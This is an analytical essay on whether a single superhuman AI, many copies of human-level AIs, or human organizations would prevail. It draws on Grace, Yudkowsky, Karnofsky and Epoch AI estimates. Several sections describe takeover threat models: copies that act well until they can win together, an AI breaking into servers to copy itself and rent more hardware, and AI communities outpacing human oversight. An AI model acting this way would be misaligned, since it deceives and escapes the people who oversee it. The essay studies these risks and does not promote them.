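Suppose a molecular machine has to work chemically and mechanically, and a computer has to be able to control it. A chemist may know that a certain bond will break under load, while the engineer who chose the design doesn't know enough chemistry to ask. If they never discuss it, the project loses months. A mind that knew both subjects as well as the two specialists do, and could keep both in working memory (what a mind can hold and use at once), would not choose that design.

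Specialists can avoid such mistakes by talking to each other, but this gets harder as a project grows. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 100,000 people form about five billion, so nobody in a large project can talk to everyone. Managers decide who needs to know what, often without knowing what will turn out to matter. A unified mind would not have to make those decisions.

A single mind would also have one goal. Members of a team compete for credit and defend their own ideas, and may stay quiet about problems that would embarrass them. Yudkowsky half-seriously proposes the "hero theory", in which any organization has room for only one to five people allowed to be important, and everyone else senses this and stops trying. The theory would explain why a ten-person startup often seems about as innovative as a company of ten thousand, though he doesn't find the mechanism very plausible.

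Whether an AI would have these advantages depends on how it works. Copying a language model copies everything it learned in training, so ten instances have the same skills. But each has its own limited working memory, and they usually share what they find out afterwards by sending each other text, as people do, which makes them closer to a well-matched team than to one mind. Even a single large model runs on many chips that have to exchange data. In the comments on *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, one commenter says that organizations have severely diminishing returns, and another replies that computing clusters do too, since doubling the processors doesn't double the speed.

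Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied briefly to Grace, saying among other things that ribosomes show that "cognition-bound superpowers" exist. Ribosomes are the molecular machines in living cells that read genetic instructions and assemble proteins from them, so they prove that tiny programmable factories are physically possible. People would gain enormous power if they could work out which instructions to give ribosomes, or how to design better ones, and in Soares's view they lack the thought needed to do so.

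The ribosome is good evidence that technology far better than ours is possible, but not that thought is all we lack to build it, because evolution produced ribosomes through trial and error on a vast scale, without thinking.

Soares's other reply was to Grace's argument that the usual case for AI risk would apply equally well to corporations, since they are goal-directed and can do far more than any individual, yet few people expect them to end humanity. Soares answered, as in the chimpanzee argument, that people don't add up to a superintelligence when they form a corporation. A company of 100,000 can do more work than anyone alone, but he thinks the best ideas it produces are still roughly ones that a single member could have.

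In the discussion of Sotala's post, Kosoy makes the milder and perhaps more defensible claim that societies scale much worse than linearly. Groups do have advantages. For instance, AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* notes that teaching someone a task often takes less effort than letting them work it out alone, but it also says that output rarely grows in proportion to the number of people.

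Suppose, for example, that a group's output grows with the square root of its size. A field of twenty people then achieves about 4.5 times as much as one person, so a single mind worth ten people would outdo the whole field. A project of 100,000 people achieves about 316 times as much as one person, which is over thirty times as much as the AI. The square root is an arbitrary choice, but any similar curve gives the same pattern. Kosoy's point therefore matters much more when the AI competes with a small field than when it competes with an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

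### Whether the step can happen twice

The most common objection to the chimpanzee comparison is that the step from chimpanzee to human can't be repeated. Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) argues that people differ from chimpanzees mainly in that they can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from each other, and cooperate more. Chimpanzees even do better than people on some tests of working memory. These human traits led to symbolic language and to technology that each generation improves, both of which Vinding calls zero-to-one differences. People went from having no physics to having a great deal of it, and any later mind can only add to that.

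He adds that much of the gap between us and chimpanzees came from culture, after the first humans appeared. Those humans could presumably have learned modern mathematics if someone had taught them, but it took many thousands of years for anyone to develop it.

In Henrich's account of human evolution, know-how that people passed on made larger brains and better social learning more useful, and these in turn let people pass on more know-how. A species can go millions of years without cumulative culture, but once it has a little, growth takes off. An AI that accumulated knowledge somewhat faster than people do would be an excellent additional contributor, but it would not repeat that takeoff, because people are already accumulating knowledge.

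Grace similarly observes that species exist at every level of intelligence, yet elephants don't rule gnats. If every large gap in intelligence led to domination, it should be common among animals, but only our species has taken over.

Yudkowsky anticipated much of this in 2013 and argued both sides. He accepts that writing and speech changed what thinking could achieve, but argues that brains and culture depended on each other. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly to one another, they would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. Bostrom points out that isolated bands of hunter-gatherers can do far more than apes without belonging to a giant network. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a small band inherits a lot of know-how from its ancestors.

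Yudkowsky also doubts that we have finished crossing the threshold. People pass on knowledge slowly and imperfectly, while thousands of AIs as capable as Einstein might copy complete skills to one another. He suggests we might be 1 percent of the way across. He also raises an objection to his own argument, that the first bit of sharing may be worth more than all the rest. A thousand beings that pass on 1 percent of what they learn could outdo a hundred million that pass on nothing, but a thousand that pass on everything might still not outdo a hundred million that pass on 1 percent. He answers that the printing press only improved on speech and writing but seems to have done more for civilization than either.

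Neither side can settle this by comparing us with chimpanzees, because they differ from us in both brains and culture. Chimpanzees raised in human homes didn't learn to talk in sentences or do arithmetic like children, and humans lived for a very long time without science, so neither culture nor the right brain is enough alone. But an AI that has read most of what people have written already has much of the culture, so its advantage depends on how much a better mind adds to that.

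The most relevant evidence comes from differences among people who share a culture, and it is mixed. Many people try and fail to learn linear algebra, and a group of them can't overcome this by conferring. So minds differ in quality even within our species, and it would be odd if the best mathematicians marked the upper limit. But the most gifted people have still depended on others. Von Neumann contributed far more than an average scientist with a brain of about the same size, yet he needed the rest of the Manhattan Project.

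### How much room there is above us

Better minds may not find much more than people already can. *why do people think intelligence will be easy* suggests that, since people dominate the planet through intelligence, evolution should have kept increasing it until further gains no longer outweighed the drawbacks. In that case, the returns to intelligence might already be falling steeply near the human peak. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and *The Problem*, a more recent essay defending the integrated-mind view, both mention that evolution might have stopped early because larger brains would need a wider birth canal, which would make it harder to walk upright. AI doesn't have this limit, and its developers can sometimes multiply its computing power tenfold by connecting more chips.

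Ten times the hardware doesn't give ten times the ability, however. The best measurements come from chess, where Elo ratings predict how often one player beats another. Vinding puts a novice at about 800 points and the best human ever, Magnus Carlsen, at 2882. Computers needed over four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to get from beating novices to beating Kasparov. If hardware accounted for all of this improvement, which overstates its part, each tenfold increase would have added roughly 330 points, enough to score about 87 percent in a match against the older machine. That is a clear advantage, but far smaller than the difference between a person and a chimpanzee.

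Vinding also cites estimates that perfect play would rate only about 3600. On that scale the best human is closer to perfection than to a beginner. But a player rated 700 points below an opponent scores only around 1.5 percent against them. An AI could therefore be close to the best humans on an absolute scale and still beat them almost every time, if its goal was to win a contest.

Grace separates tasks by headroom, meaning how much they could be done better than people already do them. Tic-tac-toe has none, and fork design has little, since she guesses that forks are already 95 percent as good as they can be. Some hard tasks also have little headroom. The weather is chaotic, so an AI probably couldn't forecast it much further ahead than people can. She expects plenty of headroom in contests, in work limited by thinking time, and wherever people use clumsy methods, as she says she does when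 she thinks about macroeconomics using intuitions about water. Overall she guesses that there is a lot of headroom, "but it isn't obvious".

Molecular nanotechnology could belong to either group. Nobody has built it, so it isn't like the fork, where we already have most of the value. People reason clumsily about molecules, with brains that evolved to handle sticks and stones. But it could also be like the weather, if predicting what molecules do becomes intractable as a design grows.

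Grace also thinks the AI should be compared with people who have the best available tools, including AI tools. An AI with every ability built into one mind would use them more smoothly, and could keep the final goal in view at every step. She expects this to matter mostly for quick, minor tasks. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but doesn't make much better decisions about a house, because a house is worth getting out a calculator for. A research project lasting years is more like the house. This is a good point about calculation, where people know what to ask the tool, but it is less convincing for the chemist and the engineer, because neither of them knew there was a question to ask.

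### Which "ten times" the view needs

The integrated-mind view needs an AI that thinks better than people, because extra speed alone wouldn't produce the effect. A patient person can in principle carry out any computation by following written rules, without necessarily understanding it. Yudkowsky imagines someone who can't understand linear algebra but never dies or gets bored, and who simulates von Neumann's brain by hand on an endless paper tape. The tape would eventually contain an understanding of linear algebra, but the person still wouldn't understand it. At one operation per second, simulating one second of the brain's activity would take over 300 million years, and someone ten times as fast would need over 30 million.

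More people bring more starting points and cover more ground, but someone still has to have the decisive idea. Adding people could improve the quality of thought only if merging ten minds produced one with a larger working memory and better ideas, as people who hold this view hope or fear. Nobody knows whether merging would do that, or how much improvement a tenfold increase would bring.

The chimpanzee comparison fits nanotechnology badly in one respect: chimpanzees never had the idea of a rocket, but people had the idea of molecular nanotechnology decades ago. Yudkowsky concedes that every future technology we can now imagine seems to be within the grasp of human abstraction. He adds, reasonably, that a greater capacity for abstraction might still help to build it. But the better mind would then be finding a design that works among an enormous number that don't. That is more like what a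 chess program does against a grandmaster, who can follow the winning moves afterwards but could not have found them.

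## The case that there would never be only one

Grace compares one AI with the hundred thousand people of the Manhattan Project, and the chimpanzee argument compares one mind with a crowd. People who hold the many-copies view object that there would be more than one AI. Training a model is expensive, but a trained model is a file that its owner can load onto every suitable computer available, so nobody would build a 10x human-equivalent AI and run only one copy. Even if one such AI adds very little to humanity, as the one-node view holds, all the copies running a month later may add a great deal.

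This view has more in common with the one-node view than it seems. Great technical feats may well take a large community, as Grace says, but copies of the AI could be that community. Whether they are depends on how many are running, how fast they work, and who they work for.

### Karnofsky's estimate

Holden Karnofsky makes the best-known version of the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He summarizes Bostrom's picture of an AI with abilities far beyond ours, then sets it aside to consider AIs only about as capable as people, each able to do whatever a person could do working remotely from a computer. He thinks they could still defeat humanity if they cooperated against it, because they could come to outnumber people and control more resources. He assumes in this essay that they would want to.

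Karnofsky's numbers build on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing it would take to train and to run a human-level AI. In a footnote to the Cold Takes essay, he supposes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one running copy uses 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing the two gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computing used for training could run roughly 300 million copies for a year each. If training took a year, the same machines could run that many copies around the clock as soon as it finished.

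That is over a thousand times as many workers as Intel or Google employs, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. If the Manhattan Project took 300,000 person-years, these copies would do a thousand times as much work in their first year. Karnofsky thinks their number might grow from there into the billions, with the copies earning money to rent more hardware and finding ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

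The result depends heavily on how much computing a copy needs, and Karnofsky's figure is a tenth of the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate and changing nothing else would give about 30 million copies. He says that using the report's central assumptions throughout would make the total larger but put the AI further in the future. Nobody knows how much computing a human-level AI needs, so Karnofsky's total could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred in either direction, but even a hundredth of it is three million copies.

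A commenter raised the more practical problem that a company renting servers may have no money left after training, whereas a company that owns its supercomputer can still use it. If the renter had spent 99 percent of its budget on training, the last 1 percent would pay for about three million copies instead of 300 million. Karnofsky replied that the first such AI might use up all its developer's money, but if investors had funded a speculative project, he would expect at least as much money again to be available once it had worked. Computing also keeps getting cheaper, so before long someone could afford both to train the AI and to run many copies.

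Karnofsky doesn't think deliberately running very few human-level AIs would help much. That would leave a great deal of computing power that no such AI was using. Carl Shulman, Karnofsky's friend and adviser on the essay, compares this to "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". An AI that broke into a few servers could make some copies of itself, and the copies could earn money and rent more servers. The AI would need to be good at finding security holes and have people willing to help it, but it wouldn't need to be superhuman overall.

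### How many copies run

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue from the quality of a single mind, but as a fallback they argue that there would be many AIs. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, on the companion website to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers readers who think that only a civilization could take over the world. They argue that once computers can do a task at all, they can usually do it on an enormous scale soon afterwards. For a few years only the most expensive computers could recognize speech, and then ordinary ones could. A new human being takes decades to raise and train, whereas a new copy of an AI is fully capable from the start. So once AIs are capable enough that a million instances could take over, they expect a million to be running soon afterwards.

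In a note they guess that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, were running at any moment in August 2025. They compare this to a small nation but don't put much weight on the comparison, because they don't expect an instance to be much like a person.

They are right to be careful. An instance may be doing an engineer's work or suggesting names for a cat. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tried to count the work instead. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From OpenAI's chips and the traffic on its chatbot, Epoch estimated that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. The hard part was deciding how many tokens a person's working day is worth:

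- People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. On this basis GPT-5 was doing the work of 80 million people.
- On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens. On this basis it was doing the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

Epoch settled on about 7 million "digital workers", with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, which is closer to Karnofsky's method, would have given only about 100,000. These figures cover only tasks that GPT-5 could do, so OpenAI did not have 7 million employees in any ordinary sense.

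The two counts for GPT-5 don't fit together well. If 200,000 instances had generated 19 trillion tokens a day, each would have produced about 1,100 tokens a second, much faster than chatbots usually answer. Either more instances were running or Epoch's total is too high.

Newer estimates are far larger. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI chips can be made from the specialized memory projected to ship from 2025 through 2027, since memory supply limits chip production. It then multiplies the number of chips by the number of agents each can run at once, where an agent is one continuously running session of a leading model. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the result is 33 to 171 million agents. Because agents could work nights and weekends, Li and Bye equate their hours to those of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For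 comparison, the United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion sessions of a cheaper model.

These figures describe what the whole industry's hardware could do if companies build the data centers in time, not what any one company will run.

Hall thought that an individual AI would do best by trading, and he also expected AIs to multiply rapidly. In a passage that Sotala quotes, he imagines them growing from 30,000 human-equivalents to about 5 billion in a decade, which is about 3.3 times a year. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, happens to estimate almost the same growth rate for the world's AI computing capacity since 2022. Hall's path therefore doesn't require computing capacity to grow faster than it has recently, provided that this growth continues for ten years and that the AIs can do a person's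 work at the start.

Hall's reasons had more to do with trade than with chips. AIs that think faster than people can also communicate faster, so they would increasingly deal with each other. Sotala imagines a digital mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person and wants a job done. Hiring another digital mind would feel like an hour's wait, while hiring a person would feel like a month and a half. The advantage disappears for anything that someone has to manufacture, so AIs would still come to us for those things. But Hall thought that nobody could oversee a community of AIs in real time, because a change of ideas could spread through it worldwide within minutes. In his account, trade with humans may be only a stage, which could end without any dramatic event.

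### Two hundred thousand copies of a 10x AI

Suppose a company runs 200,000 instances of a 10x human-equivalent AI, the number Yudkowsky and Soares guess for GPT-5. Together they could do the work of two million people. The world has roughly ten million full-time researchers, so the company could add about a fifth to the world's research effort. The instances would also be equivalent to about 200 times the current staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 10,000 people.

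Hardly any company would put every instance on research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of fast AI progress, has the leading company using 6 percent of its computing power to run instances that do research by the end of 2027, which is enough for about a million copies, each thinking at 50 times human speed. The same share of 200,000 instances would be 12,000.

The number of instances could also grow quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the hardware for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year. Together these trends could support an AI "population" that grows 25-fold each year. At that rate, 200,000 instances would become five million in a year, while human research effort would grow by less than 5 percent.

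The table applies these numbers to a job of 300,000 person-years, an illustrative figure for the size of the Manhattan Project. It assumes that the work divides perfectly and requires only thinking.

| Instances on the job | Human-equivalents | Compared with ten million researchers | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | One-millionth | 30,000 years |
| 12,000 | 120,000 | 1.2 percent | 2.5 years |
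| 200,000 | 2 million | 20 percent | 8 weeks |
| 5 million | 50 million | 5 times as many | 2 days |

The first row is Grace's case, and the third is roughly what people who fear a sudden breakthrough have in mind. The last row couldn't happen, because nobody could order the parts in two days. Beyond some number of copies, adding more stops helping and other things limit the speed. Still, going from the first row to the third requires no new insight from the AI or improvement in it, because the owner only has to run more copies.

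### What to deduct

The example overstates what the copies could do in several ways, including by treating them as different people. Copies of one model have had the same training, so they tend to miss the same things. If each attempt at a problem has an independent 1 percent chance of success, a thousand attempts will almost certainly include a success. But if the model fails because of something it never learned or an idea it can't form, all thousand copies will fail. An owner can reduce this problem by giving copies different tools and material, or by using models from several companies, but 200,000 instances will still have a narrower range of knowledge and ideas than 200,000 people with different educations. The instances may also have trouble working together.

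Similarity may also help AIs that want to act against people. Readers of the Cold Takes essay asked why AIs built for different purposes would want the same things any more than people do, and whether even a small difference in goals might break up their cooperation. Karnofsky thought there was no clear answer, but he put a reasonably high probability on AIs having many goals in common if their makers used very similar methods. His argument is easiest to make for copies of a single model, because they had identical training.

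A bigger limit is that most copies are already busy with customers' work, because companies run as many instances as their customers will pay for. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that today's fleets of AIs are not all working in harmony. No single company has most of the hardware, either. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. The current situation is close to what the one-node view predicts, with AIs selling their work and owners collecting the money.

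However, an owner could take the copies back. It would lose revenue, and its customers would notice, so it would do this only for something worth more than they pay, perhaps a way to improve the AI itself. In the scenario that worries Karnofsky, the owner doesn't have to decide anything. The AIs keep serving customers and behave well until they see a chance to win together.

Computing power is also limited. Copying a model costs almost nothing, but every running copy occupies chips and memory and uses electricity. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. In that case, a company that wants to run another million copies has to outbid people who already want that capacity. Supply is growing fast too. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew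 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because the newest chips are especially good at this kind of work. But *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news article on the same figures, notes that a real model ran on one of these chips at about half the calculated speed. It also says that Epoch expects growth to slow because the next generation of chips will bring a smaller jump than the last.

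The example also combines the number of instances of GPT-5 with the ability of an AI that doesn't exist, and a more capable AI may need more hardware per copy. If each instance of the 10x AI took ten times as much hardware as an instance of GPT-5, the company could run only 20,000 of them, worth 200,000 people. With 6 percent of them on research, it would have 1,200 instances worth 12,000 people. They would need 25 years for the 300,000 person-year job, which is far from an overnight breakthrough. But one company would still have the research labor of about as many people as all the leading AI companies employed in 2025.

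It is also unclear when a copy will do the work of even one person. Li and Bye compare only working hours, but an agent's hour can be worth much more or much less than a person's, depending on the task.

Most of these deductions affect how quickly the numbers become large. Only the shared blind spots limit what any number of copies could do. They matter most for problems that need an idea nobody has had, which is where the integrated-mind view is strongest.

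### When the copies work on AI

An AI ten times as capable as a person may also not stay at that level, because its owner can set it to improving AI. Better AI makes AI research more productive, which in turn leads to better AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, though METR (2026), which tests what leading AI models can do, complained in a commentary that people define the term very differently. Some apply it whenever AI helps with AI research, which already happens, while others use it to mean an acceleration that sustains itself.

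For the second kind, each gain has to more than pay for the next. Economists express this with elasticities, which measure by what percentage one thing rises when another rises by 1 percent. Suppose that making AI 1 percent better raises the output of AI research by 0.5 percent, and that raising research output by 1 percent makes AI 0.8 percent better. Going once around the loop then turns a 1 percent gain into a further gain of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 percent. The next round adds 0.16 percent, the one after that 0.064, and so on. If *k* is the product of the elasticities, the whole series adds up to

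1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*),

which for *k* = 0.4 is about 1.67 percent. The loop makes every improvement from outside two-thirds larger, and then it fades. If *k* is greater than 1, each round adds more than the one before, and the series has no limit. This is the same threshold as in Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor.

The threshold leaves out how long each round takes, which is the time between an improvement and its return as better research, including training and testing a new model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this delay separately from the strength of the loop, and also allows for progress becoming harder as AI gets better. Suppose *k* is 1.2 and a round takes six months. A gain of 1 percent in the first round would grow to about 6 percent a round after five years, slowly enough for people to watch and respond. If a round took a week, the same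 growth would take ten weeks. Someone who expects a takeover within days or weeks must therefore assume very short rounds as well as a strong loop.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, build several models of these loops and collect estimates of the elasticities. In all their models, the acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. They roughly calculate that the loops "are not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", though they seem to be getting stronger. They also distinguish broad ability from narrow ability, since an AI might become very good at the benchmarks used in AI research and hardly better at anything else. Such an AI could improve itself for a long time without getting any closer to designing a molecular machine.

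The calculation is rough, and AI companies have not published much of the data that would improve it. The paper lists what the companies could measure and share.

Other economists have asked what would happen if the automation were complete. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes two feedback loops, one in which research in each field helps the others and one in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together overcome diminishing returns, the tendency of each new idea to take more effort than the last. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes explosive within six years. This is compatible with the findings of Cunningham and colleagues, who estimate how strong the loops are now, but it suggests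 that the loops could pass the threshold without AI doing much of the work outside software.

Six years is also very slow compared with a 10x AI taking over in weeks, and there are reasons to think it could take even longer. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, argues that the usefulness of millions of virtual researchers would be limited by how well they could divide up their work and combine the results. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that computing power, energy, data, experiments and human decisions could each hold back the loop, and concludes that "positive feedback does not imply runaway growth". That is true, but we can't know from a list of possible limits which ones will bind, or when.

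Even if the loop were weak, the owner of a 10x AI would not stay limited to the equivalent of ten people. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued, the money that bought one 10x AI in January would buy thirteen by the following January, equivalent to 130 people.

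## Does one strong mind beat many weaker ones?

The three views differ first on whether many ordinary minds can substitute for one better mind. The one-node and many-copies views both require that many ordinary minds together can do far more than one good one. The integrated-mind view requires that no number of ordinary minds can match one good one on the tasks that matter. Each view could be right about some tasks, because adding minds helps more on some tasks than on others.

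### What makes numbers count

A thousand people can proofread a thousand-page book in about the time one person takes to read a page. They can work independently, and an editor can collect the corrections afterwards. They couldn't write a novel that way, because what happens on page 600 depends on page 40. Whoever writes page 600 has to wait for page 40 or guess what happens there.

Some tasks can't be divided among people, but larger groups still do better at them when a right answer is easy to recognize. If each of fifty people has an independent 5 percent chance of solving a riddle, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. If the group can't tell which answer is right and has to vote, the right answer will get two or three votes on average and may lose to a popular mistake.

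Communication also causes problems, especially when later steps depend on earlier ones, because each handover can lose a detail that somebody will need.

### Kasparov against the World

Yudkowsky cites Kasparov's 1999 internet game as evidence that a crowd can't match a better mind. The details are kinder to the crowd.

Microsoft, which hosted the game, allowed about two days for each pair of moves. Kasparov had 12 hours, the four young analysts had 12 more to publish their recommendations, the public had 18 hours to discuss them and vote, and the organizers took 6 hours to check the votes. The World played whichever move got the most votes. In 1996, Anatoly Karpov, another world champion, had easily beaten an internet crowd that chose its moves by voting alone.

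The World got much better once one person organized it. On the tenth move Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion, found a move that nobody had played in a recorded game, and she persuaded another analyst to recommend it too. It won 53 percent of the vote and opened up the game. Krush then kept a tree of possible continuations and added the suggestions and refutations that people posted on the message board. The tree kept people from repeating each other's analysis and gave voters a reason to trust her. They chose the move she recommended every time from the 10th move to the 50th, including the 18th, when the other three analysts all recommended something else.

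This nearly worked. After the 50th move only seven pieces remained, and databases that cover every position of that size show that the World could still have forced a draw as late as move 54. At that move the 16-year-old grandmaster Étienne Bacrot recommended a queen move that would have held. Krush recommended giving up a pawn instead, the voters followed her, and Kasparov won. Nobody could show in time that Bacrot's move was right, and the chess programs of 1999 were no help because they handled such endings badly. A few moves later, an email mix-up delayed one of Krush's recommendations. Then a deliberate blunder got the most votes, partly through ballot stuffing, until Microsoft threw those votes out.

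A well-organized crowd of weaker chess players brought Kasparov, the strongest player in the world, to a position he could win only if they made a mistake. But it took thousands of them, and they relied so heavily on one person to put the analysis together that when she made a mistake, the whole team made it. Kasparov also had help, since he read the World team's forum and consulted two other strong players during the game.

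### Small groups in experiments

Psychologists have compared groups with individuals for about a century. AI Impacts collected seven such studies in a survey it describes as incomplete, and the groups mostly did better. In 1924, for example, Gordon found that the average of many people's guesses at an object's weight was more accurate than single guesses, and that larger groups did better than smaller ones. In 1936, Gurnee found that groups got through mazes faster than individuals, with fewer wrong turns.

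A group can outperform individuals without thinking better together. In 1932 Shaw gave logic, spatial and word problems to individuals and to groups of four. The groups succeeded far more often, but they might have done so without talking. If one person in five can solve a problem, four people working separately have a 59 percent chance that at least one of them will. Nobody solved the last two problems, alone or in a group. Group members did correct each other's mistakes, mostly by rejecting wrong suggestions, but this wasn't enough to solve those two. This is a small example of Grace's point that a society can't solve a math problem that is just too hard for its best member.

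In Thorndike's 1938 experiment, groups did better than individuals at vocabulary tests, finishing limericks and solving crosswords, but not at making crosswords. A solver can check each answer against its clue and the letters that cross it, but someone making a crossword has to fit every word to the others, so a group has to agree on the whole grid. Designing a machine is more like making a crossword than solving one, so groups may not have an advantage there either, although a single experiment with puzzles is weak evidence.

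Adding people to a group can also stop helping while the group is still very small. In a 1952 study by Taylor and Faust, pairs and groups of four both did better than individuals at a version of twenty questions, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

In the best-known modern study of group intelligence, from 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues gave groups a range of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming, negotiation and checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, much as people who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the rest. This shared ability was related more to how well the members coordinated than to their average or highest intelligence. If that holds generally, AIs that coordinate well could have a large advantage over equally clever people. But Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta disputed the 2010 finding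 in 2017, after three studies in which the members' own IQs accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups.

None of these experiments compares a group with one person who is ten times as capable as its members, because no such person exists.

### Doubling the researchers

Economists have asked a similar question about research as a whole. Many models of economic growth, following Charles Jones, assume that *N* researchers working at the same time produce *N*^λ times as much as one. The exponent λ, called the duplication parameter, is normally between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, nobody's work overlaps, and doubling the number of researchers doubles output. If it is lower, some researchers make the same discovery or follow the same dead end, so doubling their number multiplies output by only 2^λ, or about 1.68 when λ is 0.75.

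If one mind produces *m* times as much as an ordinary researcher, the same formula implies that *m*^(1/λ) ordinary researchers would match it. The table gives this number for *m* = 10, along with the output of 200,000 copies of an AI, the number Yudkowsky and Soares guessed for GPT-5. The values of λ are illustrative.

| λ | Doubling the team multiplies output by | People needed to match one mind worth ten | 200,000 copies produce as much as |
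|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 200,000 with no overlap |
| 0.75 | 1.68 | 22 | about 9,500 with no overlap |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 100 | about 450 with no overlap |
| 0.25 | 1.19 | 10,000 | about 21 with no overlap |

A lower λ therefore supports the integrated-mind view and weakens the other two. In the first row, the hundred thousand people of the Manhattan Project would produce ten thousand times as much as the one strong mind, but in the last row they would produce less than twice as much.

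Nobody knows the right value of λ, and there is no reason to expect the same value for all research. Testing a million chemicals to find one that sticks to a protein is probably close to λ = 1, because the tests don't depend on each other. A chain of discoveries in which each depends on the last is probably much closer to 0.

The decline in output per researcher doesn't settle the question either. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues estimated that it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. That figure doesn't separate duplicated work from harder problems, and one strong mind would avoid only the duplication.

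### One agent against several

Researchers can give a fixed amount of thinking to one AI or divide it among several, an experiment that is impossible with people. Kim, Gu and colleagues did this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model worked either as a single agent, which carries out a task step by step using tools such as a web browser, or as a team of agents. In some teams the agents worked separately and a final step joined their results. In others they debated as equals, reported to a coordinator, or did both. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, team and task.

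Kim and colleagues gave the single agent more rounds of reasoning to make up for the team's extra members. The table shows the average results on five of their six sets of tasks. The changes are relative. For example, the best finance teams succeeded on 63 percent of tasks, compared with 35 percent for a single agent.

| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Change with a team, from worst to best |
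|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The financial questions were easy to divide among agents. One could follow regulatory news while another read company filings and a third studied the effect on operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. The steps in the Minecraft tasks had to be done in order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the rest of the budget went to messages.

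Averaged over all the tasks, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents. Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation to the results, in which more capable models did reliably better and the number of agents had no clear effect of its own. This is the closest thing to a direct test of quality against numbers, and it favors quality. It isn't a strong test, though, because the teams had at most four agents, the models were fairly close in ability, and the equation explained less than 40 percent of the variation in the results held back to check it.

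They also proposed a rule of thumb that teams tend to help on tasks where a single agent succeeds less than about 45 percent of the time, and tend to hurt on easier ones. If the rule is right, adding agents helps most on hard problems, which would support the many-copies view. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule on about 7,950 simulated customer service conversations. Teams scored on average 28 percentage points lower than single agents. In the two cases where the rule predicted that teams would do better, they scored 13 and 22 points lower. With no limit on computing, the best result for a team was to match the single agent while using 5.5 times as much computing.

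The design of the teams probably made the result worse. The planning agent couldn't see the descriptions of the tools that another agent used, and when it ordered changes to records, the second agent carried them out exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. Customer service is also hard to divide among agents, since only one can talk to the customer. But the rule was already shaky because, as Yang and Shi point out, the statistical effect behind it is no longer significant under a stricter correction that Kim and colleagues themselves applied.

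Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason why handovers cost something. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything that a single agent has in front of it, and *M* the message that it passes to a colleague. The agent makes *M* out of *C*, so *M* can't contain more information about *Y* than *C* does:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

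where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that has *C* could write the message to itself and then do whatever the colleague would have done. It can therefore do at least as well as the colleague.

They tested the systems on questions that require several facts in succession, and gave each system the same budget of reasoning tokens. With every budget except the smallest, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best. The smallest budget, 100 tokens, was too small for any system to reason usefully.

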